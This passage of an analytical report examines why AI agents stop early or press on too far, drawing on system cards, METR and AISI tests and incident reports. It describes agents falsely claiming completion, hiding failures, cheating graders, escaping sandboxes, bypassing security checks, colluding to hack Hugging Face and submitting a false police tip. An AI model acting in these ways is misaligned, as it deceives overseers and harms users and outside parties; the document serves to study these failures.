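Sonnet 5 also rarely stopped early, for the same reason. It usually used up its budget before it got far enough to believe it had finished or to give up. It chose to end at most 6 of its failed attempts, while Astra chose to end 17 and Opus 5 chose to end 27 and 23. Ranking these models by premature stops alone would therefore put one of the weakest ahead of the strongest.

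Astra's early stops were mostly honest, since it reported failure in 14 of the 17. It solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, and at most 9 of its failures can have been on the tasks it never solved. At least 5 of the 14 reported failures were therefore on tasks it completed in another attempt. We can't tell whether it stopped too soon in those cases, because it might already have knocked the object out of reach.

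The reliability of a model's claims also depends on what the model can observe. About 73% of Opus 5's success claims here were correct, compared with 88% of its completion claims in *BABA-Bench*, where it could read messages and forms instead of judging a scene from images. Advani's results for Qwen3-Max-Thinking showed that general ability doesn't guarantee a low rate of false claims per failure.

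### What Anthropic measured across generations

Developers test their models before release and publish many of the results in a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's cards address early stopping directly, but the tests change from one card to the next.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, describes agentic "laziness": stopping prematurely, giving incomplete answers and cutting corners. During reinforcement learning, agents had begun to reach the limit of the context window more often. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of the window it had used. The model learned to wrap up near the limit and to reason more persistently when it was far away. Anthropic found this effective at limiting laziness when combined with other measures, but doesn't report how often laziness occurred or how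 much each measure contributed.

The passage makes the budgeting explanation of context anxiety more plausible, because it confirms that Anthropic trained at least one model of that generation to decide when to finish based on its context window. Sonnet 4.5, which came out shortly before Haiku 4.5, may have learned something similar but misjudged how much room it had left. If so, training meant to prevent one kind of early stop might have caused another, although later models largely stopped doing this.

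By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting how often its models left failures out of summaries of coding work. *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, describes a test that gave the model a record of coding work and asked for a summary. The record contained failures a user would probably miss, such as unfinished features. According to the commentary, Opus 4.8 left out the failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. These figures are close to a rate per failure, because every record contained failures. They don't show when a model stops, because the record was prepared in advance.

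The Opus 4.8 card had three other tests of diligence, and the card for Opus 5, released two months later, had tests with similar names. The table compares the four.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Can we compare them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports results from flawed data without comment | Never | Never | Yes, but neither can improve |
| Guesses the syntax of an unfamiliar command | Near-perfect score | Better than all earlier models | Yes, but little room was left |
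| Investigates lazily | Perfect at tracing a hidden limit through code | Perfect at leaving healthy machines running | No, the tasks differ |
| Hides failures when summarizing work | 3.7% | No matching test in the honesty section | No |

The two tests of lazy investigation differ. The Opus 4.8 test checked whether the model would follow a value through several files or guess from the variable names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 instead describes simulated failures on a computing cluster, where the evidence is confusing and a careless agent may take a healthy machine out of service. The right decision in every problem is to leave things alone, so an agent that glanced at one log and then did nothing would also get full marks. Anthropic acknowledges this and says Opus 4.7 beat the stronger Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant to act, not because it investigated more thoroughly.

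Anthropic also runs a broad automated audit. An investigator model put Opus 5 through about 3,200 simulated sessions, and a judge model scored each one on several dozen dimensions, including "false completion claims", which are claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 misled users about as often as recent models, or less often. It highlights large reductions in deception, important omissions and undisclosed lazy behaviour, but not in false completion claims.

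These scores are averages over all sessions, including those where the agent did its work properly, so they behave like a rate per run. A model that fails less often would get a better score for false completion claims even if it were no more honest about its failures. Judge models were also poor at recognizing such claims in Advani's tests, although Anthropic's judge was a newer model and judged different material.

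### Perfect test scores and unfinished work

People who used the same models for real work still saw agents stop early. *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* quotes the Opus 4.8 card, which lists "excessive hesitation and early stopping" among the complaints of Anthropic's own pilot users. In one session, a user asked the agent to test a program's billing by running a scan and then checking the charges against the log. After much trouble, the agent got the scan to run, but it said it was done and asked whether there was anything else without having checked the charges.

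In another session, which lasted three days, the agent was supposed to monitor a series of automated tests until they passed. It kept reporting that it was monitoring them, although the monitoring process had stopped. When the user asked directly, it admitted that it had not been monitoring them.

The commentary attributes these cases to the agent saving effort where nobody is scoring it. That is possible, but in the monitoring case the agent had started the process and may have wrongly assumed that it was still running, which would explain the case just as well. In the billing case, the agent seems to have treated a difficult and visible milestone as the goal.

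Another passage is harder to explain as a mistake. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the draft card against internal discussions, and the review described Opus 4.8 "stopping early and framing this as a principled limitation". It cited evidence from inside Opus 4.8 suggesting that the model was aware of the shortcut. If that evidence is sound, the agent knew it was leaving work undone, as a satisficer with a low standard or a model seeking approval might. But the passage is Mythos Preview's summary of what Anthropic staff had reported, and it doesn't include the underlying measurements.

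Anthropic warned that its diligence tests for Opus 4.8 were short "toy" evaluations that only weakly predict behavior in long contexts, where these failures are most likely. It also argued that as models improve, it becomes more likely that "Claude does notice this information, but still does not surface it". If so, a strong model that leaves a failed test out of its report has probably seen the failure, which a weak model would often have overlooked.

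Mythos 5, released in June 2026, never reported flawed data uncritically in Anthropic's test, and neither did Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. But its recurring failures in Anthropic's internal use included skipping verification steps that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts, according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an account of 886 sessions. Saving effort is a weak explanation for skipping such easy checks, as it was for the broken game that Opus 4.5 built alone.

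Reports on Opus 5 are mixed. Some outside users found that it investigated too little or didn't fully complete their instructions. Anthropic's own staff saw it get stuck in loops of self-correction, rechecking answers it had already verified, especially at higher effort settings. A single fixed standard for "good enough" doesn't easily explain both behaviors, though the two groups may have used different settings and given it different work.

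Training records show the same mixture. Anthropic used automated summaries to review about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. The model often added repairs, tests and files that nobody had requested, but it also sometimes submitted programs without running them. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning, "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust," and then submitted the program. It had identified the need for a check but substituted a weaker one. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened, so the example shows only that the fault still occurred in a model with near-perfect scores for diligence.

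Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the Opus 5 card and flagged two related gaps. The draft understated internal measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them, and it didn't discuss the model passing on other agents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic revised the card and plans to measure both behaviors. Until then, an agent that coordinates others could repeat their false completion claims without affecting its score.

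### Consistent and scattered failures

If early stopping came from a stable goal or standard, we might expect a model to fail in much the same way each time it repeats a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent failures are. They divided a model's error into *bias*, the part that repeats across attempts, and *variance*, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

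error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same error every time, to 1, where its errors have no consistent direction.

For programming tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. Suppose the shop's agent tries the date bug three times and repairs only the invoices each time. It always passes the same test and fails the same two, so its error-incoherence is 0. Now suppose it repairs only one part per attempt: first the invoices, then the reminders, then the export. Each attempt still fails two of the three tests, for an average error of 2/3. The agent passes each test a third of the time, which gives a squared bias of 4/9 and a variance of 2/9. Dividing the variance by the average error gives an error-incoherence of 1/3.

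The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied. This could be because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly less consistent.

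Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but stayed as scattered or became more so on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably over many steps.

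Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be too inconsistent to reflect the pursuit of any stable goal. For early stopping, this would make noise, such as losing track of the work, a more likely explanation than satisficing or reward seeking. But they measure inconsistency in outcomes, which can vary even when the stopping rule is stable. In the example above, an agent that always stops after one passing test, but starts with a different file each time, has an error-incoherence of 1/3, even though it is consistently satisficing with a very low standard. Simon's rule does not specify the order of search, so we should expect results to vary whenever several options are good enough.

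The measure is also tied to the success rate by definition. If a model passes a single test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is simply p. The more often a model passes, the more scattered its failures count as being, whatever the reasons for them. This can't explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts, which had similar scores, but it matters when comparing strong models with weak ones.

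The repeated attempts in *CodeActionBench* suggest that the harness can also affect whether a model fails every attempt at a task or only some. In Claude Code, 33 of Opus 5's 41 failures came on tasks it never solved. In the researchers' harness, 18 of 38 did, although Opus 5 had almost the same total number of successes. These counts are rough because each task had only three attempts.

The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* are also older than those in the recent system cards, and the researchers believe none of their tasks had a badly specified objective. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. A grader that runs only the invoice test does reward the wrong thing, so a stronger model would learn more reliably to stop after repairing the invoices, and its failures would become more alike.

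Researchers could test whether agents stop by a stable rule by applying the same division to the stopping point instead of the result. They would run each task many times and record what the agent had checked when it stopped and what it knew was still unresolved. If those conditions stayed the same while the outcomes varied, the agent would more likely be following a stable standard than stopping at random.

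### Where progress is measurable

False claims per run have declined most clearly, because stronger models complete more tasks and so have fewer failures to misreport. Disclosure has also improved on short tests where the model can find the failure. Both trends fit most explanations of early stopping, including satisficing, since a strong model that aims only for a modest standard can still complete the task.

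Stronger models still stop early and falsely claim success on tasks near the limit of their ability. Opus 5 claimed success in about half of the robot failures on which it gave a verdict, and users found unfinished work from models with perfect diligence scores. Astra's robot results are more encouraging, with 3 false claims in 20 failures, but that sample is too small to establish a higher level of honesty.

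We can't tell from these measurements whether agents stop early on long tasks less often than they did a year ago. Haiku 4.5's card gives no rate for laziness, and later cards measure related faults. A fair comparison would run old and new models in the same harness and give the stronger model harder tasks, so that both failed about equally often. Both would need a budget large enough that most runs ended because the model stopped, not because the budget ran out. If the stronger model then left less work unfinished by choice and reported more of its failures, its stopping behaviour would have improved along with its ability.

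## Incidents and tests in which agents pressed on too far

During 2026, AI developers and outside investigators described agents whose fault looks like the opposite of stopping early. When these agents met an obstacle, they worked around it instead of ending the run, and some broke into other organizations' computers. Early stopping might therefore be a temporary weakness. On this view, agents used to stop because they could do no more, and stronger agents will pursue an outcome as far as they can.

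To assess this, we need to know what the agents were trying to achieve. An agent may go to great lengths because it is trying to get the best possible result, or because it is only trying to pass and can't do so in the usual way.

### An hour spent on an unauthorized upload

OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a *sandbox*, a closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

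In one test, the new model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models found no weakness and gave up on posting there.

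This supports the idea that persistence replaces early stopping, because OpenAI compares generations of models at the same obstacle. But the upload did not improve the result. An agent trying to train the small model in as few steps as possible would have spent the hour on a better method, whereas this one acted as if it had one item left on a list. It may also have pressed on partly because it had forgotten OpenAI's instruction, not only because it was determined to finish. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer.

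In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved. It tried to recover their private solutions from the evaluation's servers, and when a security check blocked it, it worked around the check. It openly described this in its reasoning and to the user. Forgetting is a poor explanation, and so is a search for the best outcome, since a copied solution would be no better than the existing ones. The model was apparently trying to get an acceptable answer, with little regard for the method.

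OpenAI paused access, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can halt it. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. Because OpenAI introduced the extra training and the monitor together, we can't tell how much the model's own behaviour improved.

### Passing without doing the work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted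 hidden code that gave the expected answer.

Sol's estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding those attempts also left no data for several informative long tasks, so METR must have judged that every attempt at them involved cheating.

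An agent that cheats on a programming task leaves the work undone, just as one that stops early does. Suppose the shop's agent can't repair the export file, so it rewrites the export test to pass and reports success. The accountant still gets the wrong dates, and the test no longer reveals the problem. A single failure can therefore involve both doing less than the owner asked and taking a step the owner would have forbidden.

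METR's results don't show why Sol cheated or how often it tried an honest solution first. METR believes that the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can also affect the rate of cheating.

A much larger incident gives better evidence about motives. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit software weaknesses. An agent had to use one specified weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

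Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents wrote and did. Within hours, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified weakness. An agent that required only a correct flag would have submitted it and stopped. These agents continued for days because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of the run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

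The agents put in enormous effort, but they did it to get a passing score. How far they went also depended on what they believed about the grader, since a scorer that checked only the flag would have given them no reason to continue. This is stronger evidence of reward seeking during real agent work than Fu's observations, which came without counts, because the investigators had access to over a thousand transcripts.

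The agents weren't always simply pursuing their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. Some of these agents had little to lose, because their budget was nearly gone or they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. But the investigators also found that agents were generally inclined to help each other, which led agents to join the attack even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task.

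Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched, so their findings don't show how many agents with an impossible task stopped and reported failure.

### An agent that tried to quit

In separate incidents, four Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As in ExploitGym, each model had to find a flag.

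One of them was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally broke its target, making the exercise impossible. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, it tried to exit eight times but couldn't. It then looked for other ways to finish, mistook another organization's computer for part of the exercise, and broke into it.

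Up to that point, the agent had done what its developers would have wanted, since stopping is the right response to an impossible task, but the harness didn't let it stop. Cai and colleagues' verifier gates also kept agents working, but in their file-finding tasks the agents often just spent the extra time resubmitting duplicates. An agent with hacking tools and an internet connection can do far more damage in the same time. A gate is therefore risky if it doesn't let agents stop when a task is impossible, although a single run doesn't show how often this leads to harm.

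An internal research model broke into other organizations' systems, then stopped as soon as it identified them as real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 was more persistent and stopped only when Anthropic edited the record to include unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

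Anthropic attributes these incidents partly to "recklessness", which it defines as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. Finding the flag counts as success and there is nothing better to find, so the incidents aren't evidence that the models were maximizing in any broader sense.

The other problem Anthropic identified was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same tool results to copies of the model without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

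This complicates the explanation that agents stop early because they wrongly believe they are done, which assumes that the false belief is an innocent mistake, unrelated to the agent's goal. If an agent's goal can bias how it interprets evidence, so that it concludes "this is a simulation", an agent about to close a task might be biased towards "this is finished" in the same way. Anthropic's experiments didn't cover completion claims, so this remains a guess.

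### A false tip from a small model

Overstepping doesn't require a particularly strong model or a long run. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less serious cases. In one, a model was practising on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the form on the real government website, according to PhillyVoice. Other models worked around fees or access controls to reach data they needed.

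Anthropic classes most of these cases as "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes its definition, which covers cases where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The case of the government form fits this definition well. The model could have reported that the copy was broken, but it found another form that let it complete the task.

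The case that attracted the most attention is a weaker example of an agent pressing on too far. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and had seen somebody "matching the description" in the area, then submitted the form. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives.

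Haiku 4.5 hadn't met any obstacle. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anat Lior, a law professor writing in PhillyVoice, argues that the model treated any action not on this list as acceptable.

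A satisficer could easily act this way. If its standard was "perform a task on this page without breaking a listed rule", sending a tip was an obvious way to meet it. That standard would leave out the effect on a police investigation, just as the shop agent's standard could leave out the year of changes lost by restoring an old copy. There is no sign that Haiku 4.5 was looking for the best possible example task. Its tip referred to a description although the page described no suspect, so it was careless even about making the tip plausible.

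Haiku 4.5 is also the model whose system card discusses "laziness". The tip suggests that an agent can cut corners and overstep at the same time, since this one put very little work into an action that affected other people. Anthropic had trained the model to reason more persistently when it had plenty of room in its context window, but nothing published connects that training with the tip.

Mythos 5 is a better example of one model with both faults, because the observations are more specific. In Anthropic's internal use, it skipped verification steps that took almost no effort, but in the security exercise it went to extensive lengths to finish, so no single level of effort describes its behavior in both. However, the two kinds of work differ, and only the exercise had a flag that would have made it clear to the model whether it had succeeded.

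### Whether overstepping grows with capability

If models pursue outcomes more strongly as they become more capable, instead of stopping early, they should also overstep more often. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports results consistent with this from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off.

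These percentages count completed attacks, so they reflect both willingness and skill. Suppose both models attempt such an attack in 40% of runs, but Astra succeeds in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%. Astra would then complete an attack in about 29% of runs and Sol in about 6%, although the two models are equally willing. To find out whether Astra is more inclined to overstep, we would have to compare how often each model tries.

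OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket, a software security company, cites OpenAI's statement in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less favourable independent findings. The tests evidently differed in some way that affected the ranking.

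Anthropic's comparisons mostly favour its later models. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions. The table lists these results alongside those for Sol and Astra.

| What the test counted | Earlier model | Later model |
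|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks that nobody requested (AISI) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |
| Going beyond the authorized target (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |
| Harmful action when no permitted solution exists (Anthropic) | Mythos 5, about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30% |
| Failures on a test of destructive actions (Anthropic) | Opus 4.5, 25.0% | Mythos Preview, 0.8% |

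Three of the four comparisons show less overstepping in the later model, so overstepping doesn't simply increase as models improve. But the developers ran all three, and they had reason to train against faults they already knew about. In the simulated version of Anthropic's incident, the company's models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They could behave better or worse in a real system.

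### Selected cases and unusual conditions

Published incidents are poor evidence of how common this behaviour is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and METR adds more as it finds them, so the list isn't a random sample of agent runs. An agent that breaks into a company leaves a victim and may make the news, while an agent that gives up when it is blocked leaves only an unfinished task. Comparing counts of published incidents would therefore overstate how common overstepping is relative to early stopping.

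In a more systematic search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no break-in of similar severity beyond the four incidents it already knew about, which involved seven runs. This suggests that such break-ins are very rare in its testing, but the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for possible internet access and similar signs. In most of the rest, an agent willing to attack an outside system probably couldn't have reached one.

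Less serious cases can also go unnoticed. Haiku 4.5 sent its tip in July, and Anthropic discovered it only in late September. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records but didn't know what it was.

The conditions were also unusual, because an agent in a hacking exercise is supposed to get past barriers, and its developers often switch off safeguards to measure what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that such evaluations favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even a rare kind of failure should turn up occasionally.

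According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, AISI reported in August that agents had taken 17 unsanctioned actions in its hacking tests, 15 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets under those conditions. The tests show what these models can do with few restraints, so they are a poor guide to how the models would handle a shop's date bug.

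This objection is weaker for OpenAI's internal model, which overstepped while doing research, and for Haiku 4.5, which was browsing ordinary websites. Neither was told to attack anything. PhillyVoice notes that several cases in Anthropic's October report also came from ordinary use of Haiku 4.5.

Greater access raises the number of incidents even if agents don't change. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found models circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of their outputs. Lior points out that if agents carried out a million tasks a day, a mistake in one of every 10,000 would happen about 100 times daily. More agents, longer runs and more tools all provide further opportunities. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after its October findings.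 It may therefore find fewer such incidents next year even with the same models.

### Replacement, coexistence or a common cause

Early stopping could relate to these cases in three ways. The first is *replacement*, in which agents stop early while they are weak and pursue outcomes harder as they become stronger. OpenAI's comparison of its long-running model with earlier ones fits this best. But if replacement were the general pattern, the strongest models should no longer leave easy work unfinished, and users and developers still found Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 doing so. Later models also overstepped less in most of the available tests.

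In the cases described here, the agents were trying to get a flag, an accepted answer or a completed step. Some used extreme means, but none kept going for a better result once it had what it needed. The cases therefore don't show agents moving from modest goals to unlimited ones, which would make replacement more worrying. Armstrong's argument that satisficing permits drastic means applies to such agents even if none ever becomes a maximizer.

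The second reading, *coexistence*, is that early stopping and overstepping are separate faults with separate triggers. An agent may stop when it sees something that usually comes at the end of a task, such as a passing test, and may work around a restriction when the task is clearly unfinished and the permitted route is blocked. The same model would then do both in different situations, as Mythos 5 did. The rule-breaking runs in *BABA-Bench* also fit this reading, since agents there often closed a patient's case too soon and at other times completed one without the patient's permission.

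The view that agents both stop early and press on too far fits the evidence well, partly because almost any mixture of the two faults is compatible with that view unless we can specify the triggers in advance. Whether an agent can see that its task is complete can't be the whole trigger, because Claude Code and Codex fell short of 100 files in most of Cai and colleagues' tasks even though they could check the count at any time.

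On the third reading, both faults arise because the agent pursues the grader's approval. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the shop's agent and each further step subtracts 0.01. After repairing the invoices, the agent estimates its chance of approval at 0.95 and expects five more steps to raise it to 0.97. Those steps would add 0.02 in expected value but subtract 0.05, so the agent stops.

Now suppose the grader tests the export file, which the agent has no permission to edit. The agent puts its chance of approval at 0.05, but expects to raise this to 0.80 by spending 30 steps getting around the restriction. The gain of 0.75 is much larger than the 0.30 it would lose, so it continues. The same rule makes the agent look lazy in the first case and reckless in this one.

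A satisficer could produce the same pair of results. If it requires at least a 0.75 chance of approval, it stops at 0.95 in the first case and works until it reaches 0.80 in the second. Tracing both results to the grader's approval therefore doesn't settle whether agents satisfice or maximize.

The Hugging Face incident supports this reading best, since the agents had correct flags and kept working only because of what they believed about the scorer. Sol's cheating in METR's tests also fits. Other cases need a different explanation. Haiku 4.5 had no obvious grader to please with its tip, and the agents that risked their own tasks to help others weren't simply maximizing their own scores.

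The link to training is also unproven. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging it. That analysis concerned how the model interpreted evidence, so it doesn't rule out that training rewarded persistence itself. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations that trace such behaviour to particular training runs.

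If approval does drive both faults, developers can't remove either one just by changing how hard they push agents to work. A stricter grader gives the agent a reason to finish the reminders and the export, but also a stronger reason to get around the restriction when it can't finish them honestly. Giving credit for reporting that a task is impossible would weaken the incentive to get around the restriction. It would also encourage the agent to call difficult tasks impossible, unless the grader can tell which ones are.
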